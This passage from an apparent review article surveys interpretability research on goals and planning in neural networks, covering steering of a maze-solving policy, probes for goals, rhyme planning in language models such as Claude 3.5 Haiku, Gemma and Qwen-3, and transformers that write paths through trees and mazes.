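Walls make the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese a poor guide to the length of the walk, so an agent that cared only about reaching the cheese quickly would ignore it. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby helps to trigger the pursuit, but the evidence is weak. Dropping this distance lowers accuracy only to 81.7%. Its coefficient is negative in their model with three distances but positive in the larger model with six, a typical sign of correlated predictors.

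The group first described the work in a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, which gives a more vivid example. In one maze, the mouse takes a four-square detour for the cheese. In another, it does not take a two-square detour, although the cheese is closer by either measure of distance.

Mini and colleagues take the predictability as evidence that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The predictability does count against a random choice, but a single rule that weighs the pull of the cheese against the pull of the corner would make the network's choices just as predictable. So we can't determine from the regression how many goals the network has.

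### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels in which the pattern of activations moved with it. Channel 55, for example, has positive values around the cheese and mostly negative ones elsewhere.

They then patched the 11 channels with activations from a second maze and checked whether the most likely move at the decision square changed. If these channels carry only the position of the cheese, patching from a maze with different walls but the same cheese position should not change the move. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes and in 40% when it was in a different place.

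So the channels do affect the decision, mostly through the position of the cheese. The 11% shows that they also carry something else. A second measure is less favourable. In 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in the move probabilities over every open square and compared the 11 channels with 11 others chosen at random:

| Average change in move probabilities | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
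|---|---|---|
| Cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a clearly larger effect when the cheese position differed. But contrary to the simple hypothesis, they also had more effect than the random channels when the position was the same. Mini and colleagues admit that these results are weaker than they expected. They suggest that the channels they picked may have a large influence in general, and that averaging over all squares can hide big changes at a few important ones.

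### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Mini and colleagues changed a single activation in the network. They left the cheese where it was, chose a place in the maze, and set the corresponding value in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often ignored the cheese and went towards the chosen place. Because the network has no memory, they had to repeat the edit at every step.

The edit sometimes failed to redirect the mouse, which also sometimes fails to go to real cheese. The edit failed more often when the chosen place was far from the route to the top-right corner.

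To measure how well an edit works, they used the normalized path probability. The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. If the path has t steps and the network gives the correct move at step i the probability pᵢ, the measure is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

The normalized path probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves to a square. Suppose a square is three steps away and the correct moves have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Their product, 0.216, is the chance that the mouse walks straight there, and the cube root of 0.216 gives a normalized path probability of 0.6. Taking the root keeps distant squares from scoring low merely because more probabilities are multiplied together.

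Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted every open square of 13 × 13 mazes in turn. The average probability per step along the path to the target was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. The chance of completing a whole path without a wrong turn is lower. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to the target 1.3% of the time; at 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. It might still get there after a wrong turn, which the measure doesn't count.

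Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese outside the 11 channels.

To obtain these figures, the researchers placed the mouse on each square of the path, ran the network and read off the probability of the correct move. They used the network's output, a move in a game, only as information and did not have to execute it.

However, the network may not use a value as high as +5.5 on its own. Mini and colleagues tuned that value by hand on one maze. In two language-model tasks, *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports that effective steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change in the activations, and that vectors of natural length did very little. The patching results are less open to this doubt because the inserted values came from the maze network's own forward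 passes, though their combination with the other 117 channels could still be unusual.

Researchers have since made the same kind of edit in a network that controls a robot. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) describes a method that holds chosen neurons of this network, OpenVLA, at a set value while it runs. The chosen neurons seemed to represent concepts from the model's earlier training on images and text, whereas channel 55 in the maze agent marks a place.

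### The cheese vector

Mini and colleagues also steered the network with whole vectors of 32,768 numbers. To compute the cheese vector, they ran the network twice with the mouse on its starting square, first with the cheese in the maze and then without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first.

With only two activations, the runs might give (3, 1) with cheese and (1, 1) without, so the cheese vector would be (2, 0). On the starting square, subtracting this vector gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese. If the activations are (4, 2) after the mouse has moved to another square, subtracting the vector gives (2, 2), which may not match the cheese-free activations for that square, because the mouse's position has changed the activations too. The experiment tests whether the same vector still works on these other squares.

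In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its moves partly incoherent. In some mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect on the moves as removing the cheese from the picture, but in a few it did not.

A cheese vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two tiles of where it was in the first. The vector seems to represent something like the presence of cheese in one part of the picture. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it had no effect on the pursuit of cheese, which fits this explanation because a network that already registers the cheese gains nothing from a second signal that it is there.

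### The top-right vector

Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, computed a second vector in a 2023 blog post. This top-right vector is the difference between the network's activations in an ordinary maze and in a copy where he had opened a path to the extreme top-right corner, with the mouse at the start and the cheese unchanged. The mouse sometimes ends up in a dead end short of the corner, but it often reaches the corner when the vector is added.

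The cheese vector affects the mouse's behavior only when subtracted, and the top-right vector only when added. Turner writes that he doesn't know why. The top-right vector also transfers more widely, often to mazes with quite different walls. Applying both vectors at once roughly combines their effects, so the mouse ignores the cheese and heads for the top-right corner.

The top-right vector had no effect in one small maze. At 20 times its normal strength, it made the mouse prefer to go down or left. A vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one, perhaps because the vector marks a position in the picture rather than the corner itself.

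Turner repeated the cheese-vector experiment on the other networks in the series. It worked on nearly all of those that seek cheese, though the result was ambiguous for n = 2. The effect therefore occurs in more than one network, but the networks share an architecture and a task.

### A goal, or a perception of the cheese?

A taxi driver heading for the station will end up at the harbour if someone has moved the station there on her map, or if her passenger asks for the harbour instead. The altered map gives her a false belief but leaves her goal the same, while the passenger's request changes her goal. You can't tell which happened from her route alone.

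In the discussion under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a reader asked why channel 55 should be described as part of the mouse's motivation when it might simply represent where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a place that depends on where the cheese is. In this sense, changing where the cheese seems to be changes the motivation. The reader answered that editing beliefs would not reliably control a more capable agent with complicated plans, and the researcher agreed.

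Most of the evidence suggests that the edits change what the mouse perceives, not its goal. Subtracting the cheese vector resembles hiding the cheese, and the vector is tied to one part of the picture. A mouse that ignores distant cheese also tends to ignore a distant edit, as we would expect if the edit changed where the cheese seems to be but not the rules for pursuing it. The 11 channels meet a common test for a goal representation, since they mark a location and altering them sends the mouse to a different one. But that test can't distinguish a goal from a perception when the agent pursues only one kind of object.

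A maze with two objects would allow a better test. Suppose the maze contained both cheese and a gem, and the network normally went to the cheese. If an edit sent the network to the gem while its activations still represented both positions correctly, the edit would have changed the goal without changing the perception. Mini and colleagues did not run this test.

The agent's tendency to go to the corner looks more like a goal of this kind, because no object marks the corner. But the identified channels track the cheese. Mini and colleagues suggest that the top-right vector raises the priority of going to the corner. However, the vector comes from comparing two mazes that differ in whether a path to the corner is open, so it may instead make the network respond as if there were such a path.

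Some researchers have suggested a view between the two. According to the blog post's discussion, channels such as 42 and 88 both represent the cheese but seem to trigger pursuit under slightly different conditions. If so, the same channels partly mix perception and motivation.

### Reading a goal from other trained agents

Probes have the same difficulty. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained a different network on the maze game. This network multiplies the outputs of pairs of filters instead of using the usual non-linear step, which makes its weights easier to analyse. They trained probes to detect whether the cheese was on one particular square, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. Probes placed after most of the network's main stages had F1 scores of about 99% or higher.

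But the score was already 99.88% after the first convolutional layer, where the network has done little more than process the picture, so it must largely reflect that the cheese is visible. Oozeer and colleagues traced the probe back to filters that together act as a cheese detector. They also found that the agent could still solve mazes with only two filters left for each output channel. But they did not choose those filters for their link to the cheese, so this result does little to show whether the detector directs the mouse.

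*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) offers a cleaner case because the target is hidden. It examines a six-layer transformer trained to predict recorded behaviour in a grid world. The agents in the recordings visited a series of subgoals, but the transformer received no labels for them. A linear probe could identify the current subgoal with an accuracy of about 30% in the early layers and about 50% from roughly the middle layers onward. After long training, the probe's accuracy dropped in the layers near the output.

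The transformer has to infer the subgoal from behaviour, so the probe is not just detecting a visible object. However, the subgoal belongs to the agents whose behaviour the transformer predicts. A network can represent such a goal to predict the next action without having a goal of its own. If its predictions are then used as actions, the same representation may help to direct behaviour, so the training target alone does not determine the representation's role.

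In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes also recover the approximate location of a goal from a language model that acts in a grid world.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more generally that many different networks can pursue the same goal, and that we should therefore not expect a goal to leave a recognisable trace. The paper illustrates this with up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A classifier given the networks' raw weights could not tell which task each network had learned.

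This is a good reason to doubt that a single detector could read goals from every network. It is a weaker objection to the maze results, because the researchers studied the activations of one network and tested them by changing its behaviour. Channel 55 still tracks the cheese in that network, though there is no reason to expect it to do so in another.

### A target without look-ahead

None of these maze experiments shows that the mouse plans its route or even looks ahead. Mini and colleagues do not report testing whether the activations at one junction represent the turn at the next. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), which studies planning in a Sokoban network, lists their paper among those that find representations without analysing the algorithm the network learned.

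The mouse may walk twenty squares to a new target, but the edit is reapplied at every step, so each forward pass only has to produce the right next move. Successful redirection therefore doesn't show that the network plans the whole route.

Still, the right move can be hard to choose, because at a junction the passage that points towards the cheese may soon end, while one that points away leads there. To choose correctly, the network needs some information about the walls further on. It might trace possible routes, rule out dead ends or recognise familiar patterns of walls, but only tracing routes clearly involves look-ahead.

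Convolutional layers pass information only between neighbouring parts of the picture, so at the layer with the 11 channels, cheese in one corner can't have affected the activations in the opposite corner. Only later layers can combine information about a distant target and the mouse's surroundings, and Mini and colleagues did not work out how those layers turn the position of the cheese into a move.

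## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

The cheese is visible in the picture of the maze, so activations that mark its position may only record part of the network's input. But a word that a language model hasn't written yet isn't in its input. If some activations represent that word several steps early, and changing them changes both the word and the text leading up to it, the model meets the conditions for forward and backward planning. Rhyming verse suits this test because the end of one line restricts the end of the next, and the words in between have to lead to the rhyme.

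### Later words in earlier activations

*Future Lens* (Pal et al., 2023) showed that a probe can predict words several places ahead from a language model's activations at a single position, but did not call this planning. Pochinkov and colleagues later found that a model's activations at the line break before a new paragraph already carry information about that paragraph's topic.

Wu, Morris and Levine consider two explanations for such results in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). A model might compute something now that it will need only later, or it might compute only what helps with the next word, which might happen to be informative about later words too. In the second case, a model about to write "lock" after "She put the key in the" has activations from which a probe might also guess "turned", although the model has prepared nothing beyond "lock". Nainani, Watts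 and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, summarise their finding as little signal of planning ahead in small models and a modest signal in larger ones.

Dong and colleagues called it planning when their probes predicted features of a whole answer. Hanna and Ameisen object that the patching experiment rarely changed the animal in a story, and they also object to the stories themselves. In one, the model writes about "a small, curious fox". Many animals are small and curious, so those words do not prepare for a fox in particular, and even a model that had chosen the fox in advance would not have needed to plan the sentence around it.

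### A rabbit at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a case in which the earlier words do matter. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing word by word and waiting until the end of the line to look for a word that both rhymed and made sense.

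Claude's individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Claude's MLP layers, which process each position separately. The transcoder has 30 million units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many respond to one recognisable concept, such as a word or a rhyme. For a given output word, the team traced which features had contributed to it and which earlier features had activated those. The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, describes the substitute network and not Claude, so the team treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in Claude.

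The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after "grab it". The sound of "it" had activated features for rhyming words, and these had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line.

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" instead and changed the rest of the line to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line has no comparison because it no longer needed one to lead to "rabbit". The attribution graph for the word "like" in the original line supports this explanation, since it shows the "rabbit" features promoting features for comparisons. "Rabbit" therefore meets the backward condition as well as the forward one.

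The team also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at different tokens, one at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

They then added the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases Claude ended its line with the added word. For example, after a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, Claude would normally write "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line is fluent and leads naturally to its last word, although it no longer rhymes. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so that feature may represent the animal more than the word.

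### What the rabbit leaves open

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not plan in the others, or the transcoder may have no features for the words it plans. Across all the prompts they tried, the graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter, and they describe their published cases as existence proofs and a biased sample. So we know that the model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

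Lindsey and colleagues take the activity of both the "rabbit" and "habit" features as a sign that Claude considers several possibilities. But the stronger feature might simply determine which word Claude writes. The experiments don't show that Claude evaluates the options by predicting the consequences of each, as Bush and colleagues require.

Claude's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment. Other researchers have turned to open models, and their results seem to conflict.

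### The same couplet in a smaller model

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters. It replied with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well as Claude's line.

Their definition of planning has two parts. First, some feature must push the model's output towards a later word. Second, subtracting that feature at an earlier position must change the word the model is writing at that point, change at least one word between that and the later word, and remove the later word from the text. They found features using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable parts much as a transcoder does.

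No group of features in the couplet passed both tests. The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Some features responded to sounds such as "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". "Habit" fits both, so the model could produce it at the last moment by combining them. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to improvise in this way.

Gemma-2-2B did sometimes plan when writing computer code, at least by this definition. Of 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the rest undecided. In one task, the model had to sort a list of subject and mark pairs by mark. Python numbers items from zero, so the code needs a "1" to pick out the mark, which is the second item in each pair. When the model wrote the comma that introduces this part of the command,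 a feature for "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

Another example is less convincing. The model used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 to compute a tetrahedral number, and suppressing a feature for "2" made it switch to a wrong formula. Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for "2" back to the first layer at the word "find", the 18th token after the start of the prompt. Judging by how their prompts begin, the description of the task starts there, so the words "tetrahedral number" would come later. A language model's activations at one word can't depend on later words, so whatever was active at "find" can't have been a plan for this formula. More likely, subtracting it disturbed the model in a way that happened to remove the "2". Nainani and colleagues warn that some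 features that pass their tests seem to respond to unrelated things.

### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a much shorter distance, in sentences like the one about the accountant, where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects.

All the models usually got "a" right. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, even where "an" was correct. The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and among the models in between, the larger ones did better.

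Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the small models' failures. A second task used sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Small models wrote "are 1 dog". They could work out the number, but didn't use it to choose the verb that came before it.

Features for the upcoming noun were active at the word before the article, even in models that often chose the wrong article. Setting these features to zero made models that had succeeded less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five greatly improved performance where models had failed, while boosting random features did not help. Changing the noun features either way had little effect on descriptions that called for "a", presumably because a model writes "a", the more common article, by default and needs information about the noun only to write "an".

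Hanna and Ameisen tested whether "accountant" directly raises the score of "an" merely because the two words often occur together. When they changed the noun features while holding all the others fixed, the effect on "an" was much weaker, so most of it normally passes through intermediate features, including some that promote the articles. A model might also store "an accountant" as a single unit, but that explanation is harder to apply to "is 1 dog left", where similar interventions worked.

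This ability varies by task. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models did worse and had few features for the coming noun. In Chinese, a number needs a measure word that suits the noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen swapped the noun features between ten Chinese sentences, and the measure word changed as expected in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. They conclude that models learn to plan for particular tasks, starting with common ones, and have no general planning mechanism.

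In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They asked questions that suggested an answer, such as "eye" or "heart", and added a steering vector at the question mark to switch one answer to the other. In every model, the choice between "a" and "an" shifted to suit the new noun.

This is consistent with the failures of the small Qwen models. A vector can make "an" more common without making it the model's first choice in most cases, and Hanna and Ameisen also found that small models had relevant features. But the vector is the average difference between activations for questions about one noun and questions about the other, so it may contain information about the article as well as the noun, and may directly increase the probability of "an".

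### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues also tested ten families of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and had another language model write 105 first lines for each. To steer from "-ick" to "-ain", they averaged a model's activations over 85 lines of each kind, took the difference between the two averages and multiplied it by 1.5. They added this vector at one token in one layer while the model completed 20 other lines, 50 times each.

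Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one. The only clear exceptions were two models that already rhymed poorly. The words before the rhyme often changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma-2-9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

A change in wording doesn't show that the new words lead up to the new rhyme, so Maar and colleagues added a regeneration test. They took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word and the whole first line, and asked the model to finish what was left. If the model still chose a word ending in "-ick" unusually often, the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely. Every model chose the matching rhyme more often than chance would predict. Lines from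 steered models raised the chance of the new rhyme about as much as ordinary lines raised the chance of theirs. The topic of the first line can't explain that, because the topic hadn't changed.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter version wrote second lines, 60% of which rhymed perfectly with the first. The researchers found features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line. When they suppressed these features and boosted those for another rhyme, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features help determine the rhyme.

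To test whether the earlier words in a steered line lead up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from an original line and from a steered one, then let the model finish each with the steering still on. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the words written under steering apparently did not make that rhyme more likely.

Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the second line was the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steered first line, which already supplied the new rhyme and left the second line less to add. A second line could therefore hint at its rhyme well enough to pass Maar and colleagues' test but make no difference in Hanna and Ameisen's, because the model relied so heavily on the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen switched the steering off, the model returned to the original rhyme in nearly all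 of the original lines but in only about 60% of the steered ones. This might be a sign of preparation, but they had selected couplets in which the model had rhymed successfully, so the figure for the original lines is too high.

Neither test shows when the preparation begins. Evidence from inside the models suggests that it often begins late. In Qwen-3, features that signal that a line is about to end make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features early in the line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two words too early, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

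Something similar happens in Gemma-2-9B. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mostly affect the output near the end of the second line. In four couplets, copying the steered activations of just these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between the original and steered wording.

Even when a model prepares late, it can prepare a few words ahead. In some of Qwen-3's couplets, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", is active before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the models continued ordinary children's stories, and sometimes got suitable phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the continuations contained the target word, adapted the words before it and stayed coherent.

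### The rhyme word and the line break

In Claude, the features for "rabbit" were active at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

The effect of steering at the last word of the first line is easier to explain without a plan. Adding the right vector at "sick" may make the model respond as if the line had ended in "pain", and a model that improvised would then look for a rhyme with "pain" too. The steering effect alone therefore does not distinguish a planned rhyme from an altered reading of the first line. The edits to the maze network raised the same difficulty. The regeneration test helps because it covers the words the model writes before the rhyme.

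Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first tested how well probes could predict later tokens. In ordinary text, a probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on token frequency. The rhyming word in a couplet also came eight tokens after the line break on average, yet in the largest models, probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes did in ordinary text.

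They also did better there than probes at the first word of the second line, and the margin tended to grow with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest version to 38 in the largest. If the probes had only picked up information that accumulates over the line, they should have done better at the later position.

Ma and Rui then checked whether the models used this information. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one line in each pair to the other. The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position in all layers.

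| Largest model in each family | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other 11 models exceeded 7% at the line break. A reader with only the probe results would have expected all three of the largest models to use the information there.

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word in a single early layer often changed the rhyme, but this lost most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. Patching the line break worked best in layer 33, where it changed the rhyme in 63% of completions. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the information these heads carry changed the rhyme in 57% of completions.

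These percentages are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of lines. The 63% is an average of results that ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. The experiment also doesn't test backward planning, because Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme and had already supplied the first few words of the second line. Maar and colleagues tested this in part for Gemma-3-27B, and found that steering at the line break affected the intermediate words about as much as steering at the last word did.

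Even so, Gemma-3-27B may not store the same thing at the line break as Claude does. The five heads copy information about the word that ended the first line, which may be only the sound to match. Claude had features for "rabbit" and "habit", words that do not appear in the prompt. A stored word would give the model a subject to write towards as well as a sound to match. Ma and Rui's results do not show whether Gemma stores a word or only a sound.

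### How much of the conflict is real?

The studies use "planning" for different things, so their headline conclusions are hard to compare directly.

| Study | Models | What counts as planning | Main place of intervention | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A represented word that shapes the line leading to it | Line break | Plans in about half of the poems studied |
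| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A feature for a later word that also changes the words before it | Any earlier position | Improvises the carrot couplet, plans in some code |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models | A represented rhyme or answer that changes earlier words and makes it more likely | Last word, line break or question mark | All of them plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | A represented word or concept that produces itself and a suitable context | End of first line, or word before the article | Plans articles, seldom whole lines |
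| Ma and Rui | 14 open models | A site where replacing activations redirects the rhyme | Last word and line break | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |

Maar and colleagues call planning universal, while Ma and Rui single out one model, but much of this disagreement disappears when we compare their results at the same positions. Both teams could change the rhyme by intervening at the last word in nearly all of their models, though Ma and Rui had little success with the smallest versions of Qwen-3. Both found that the line break matters in Gemma-3-27B but not in most other models. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B, the other model in which Maar and colleagues had found a strong effect at the line break. They also repeated their experiment on the three largest models with steering vectors instead of patches and got the same pattern, so the choice of technique isn't responsible. The two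 teams still disagree about whether an effect at the last word is evidence of a plan.

Different definitions of planning also explain part of the gap between the results for articles and those for verse. Read literally, Nainani and colleagues' criteria exclude "an accountant", because there is no word between "an" and "accountant" for the intervention to change, but Hanna and Ameisen count it as simple planning. The model does have to represent the noun before it writes the article, but the distance is so short that we learn little from it about whether a model can organise a whole line.

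The carrot couplet is different, because the two teams define planning similarly and use essentially the same prompt. In Claude, suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed the end of the line and the words before it. In Gemma-2-2B, no feature for a later word had this effect. The models probably do differ, though the teams used different tools to find features, and either could miss some. The comparison also uses only one prompt, and Claude did not show planned words in every poem.

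The studies of Qwen-3 disagree more narrowly. Maar and colleagues find that its second lines lean towards their rhymes, while Hanna and Ameisen find that this does not help the model reach a rhyme it has been steered towards. Running both tests on the same lines would show whether the results differ because of the models' writing or the measurements. Until then, the evidence supports the view that Qwen-3 prepares weakly for the rhymes in its couplets, probably over a few words, rather than planning the whole line.

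### Size and training

Larger models usually rhyme more reliably, choose "an" more often when the noun requires it, and are easier to steer towards a new rhyme. But size does not determine where a model stores the rhyme. Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B both use the line break, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B makes no noticeable use of it. Differences in architecture or training must matter too, but nobody has identified which ones.

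Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning comes late because it is hard to learn. A model must represent the later word and also learn, for each kind of sentence, how that word should affect the earlier ones. It will probably use its limited capacity for simpler improvements first. This account fits their medium-sized models, which had far fewer active features for the coming noun when they failed to write "an" than when they succeeded. The largest model had many in both cases.

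Developers first train a base model to predict existing text and then usually tune it to follow instructions, and this tuning also affects planning. In Maar and colleagues' study, tuned models generally rhymed better and showed stronger signs of planning than their base versions. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 of the programming tasks that the tuned version had solved by improvising, but only 7 of the 13 for which the tuned version had planned.

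The tasks were chosen because the tuned model could solve them, which puts the base model at a disadvantage. On the tetrahedral number task, the base model had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led it to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign feature gave the correct formula. Tuning may help a model select among plans it can already form.

In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the base versions of Qwen-3 did slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an" and clearly worse at choosing "is". The researchers attribute this to what each version was trained on, since the "an" task resembles ordinary text and the "is" task involves arithmetic.

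Base models help show whether a network has to act in order to plan, because they have learned only to predict existing text. Maar and colleagues found that lines from base models also lean towards their rhymes, and that the base version of Gemma-3-27B can be steered at the line break just as the tuned version can. A network can therefore acquire at least a limited form of planning by learning to predict text, without any reward for the results of its own output, although Hanna and Ameisen suspect that this kind of training puts less pressure on a network to plan.

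The plans in these networks also consist of text. The target "rabbit" is a word a few places ahead in the model's own output, and the steps towards it are the words in between. The experiments don't require the model to represent a state of the world it is trying to bring about, such as a box standing on its target in Sokoban. A model that writes a plan for someone else to carry out has to represent such states in some form for the plan to work, but experiments on couplets can't show whether it does. The models in these studies are also much weaker than the best systems of 2026, so their failure to plan whole lines is not good evidence that current systems can't.

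## Models trained to write out a whole plan

A route through a maze or a plan for stacking blocks has to fit a problem outside the text, whereas a rhyme only has to fit the words around it. A plan that reads well still fails if its third step moves a block that has another block on top of it. Several groups have trained transformers to write such routes and plans and then examined the networks' activations. These networks never carry out a step, so studying them can show whether a network that only writes still represents states, goals and the effects of actions.

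### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a transformer to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes and grows from a single root, with at most two branches at each node. The input lists the connections between nodes (the edges) in random order, then names one leaf (a node with no further branches) as the goal and gives the root. The network has to write every node on the path from the root to the goal. It has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, with one attention head per layer. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

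Suppose the edges are 9→14, 3→8, 5→2, 3→5, 8→1 and 5→9, the root is 3 and the goal is 14. The path is then 3, 5, 9, 14. The network starts at 3 and must choose between 8 and 5, but the edges 3→8 and 3→5 don't show which of them leads to 14. Working backwards from the goal is easier because every node has only one parent. The network works like this:

- Layer 1 copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position of 14 in "9→14" now also holds 9. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the network will produce its next node.
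- In layer 2, the attention head at the last position finds the edge that ends in 14 and copies its start, 9.
- In layer 3, the head finds the edge that ends in 9 and copies 5.
- The parent of 5 is 3, where the path has got to, so the network writes 5.

Layer 1 prepares the edges, so the other five layers can each climb one edge. A network of this kind with L layers can climb L − 1 edges in one forward pass.

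Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, which makes swaps that should change nothing if the account is right. If the head in layer 3 only supplies the node two steps above the goal, its output can be swapped for its output on any other tree with a 5 in that position, even if the rest of the tree is different. For paths of up to five edges, the network kept nearly all of its performance after such swaps, which is causal evidence about what each head contributes.

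For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas, and then joins them. When Brinkmann and colleagues patched those positions, performance was almost unchanged on paths of up to five edges but clearly fell on longer ones.

The network also has a cruder method, in which its last two layers favour children of the current node that aren't leaves. At node 5 in the example, this would favour 9 over 2, which is a dead end. It wouldn't help at the root, because 8 and 5 both have children. The method works quite well on long paths, since a long path uses up most of the 16 nodes and leaves few side branches. The network therefore has an exact procedure for short paths and relies partly on this cruder method for long ones.

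When the goal is within reach, the network has identified the nodes in between before it writes the first of them. This look-ahead is much clearer than what most of the rhyming models showed. But the network doesn't have to compare routes, because each node has only one parent. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) also points out that tree tasks in general require little real search, because there is at most one path between two nodes.

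### Changing the map without changing the prompt

A network that writes out a route might look up each connection when it needs it, or first build something like a map. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, studied two transformers that write the path through a maze. The input is text that lists the open connections between squares, then the start and the target. The models solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

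In both models, attention heads in the first layer gather information about the two squares of each connection at the semicolon that follows it. Spies and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features at these semicolons that represent particular connections. They switched on the feature for a connection that the prompt did not contain. When this worked, the model wrote a route that fitted the maze with that connection added.

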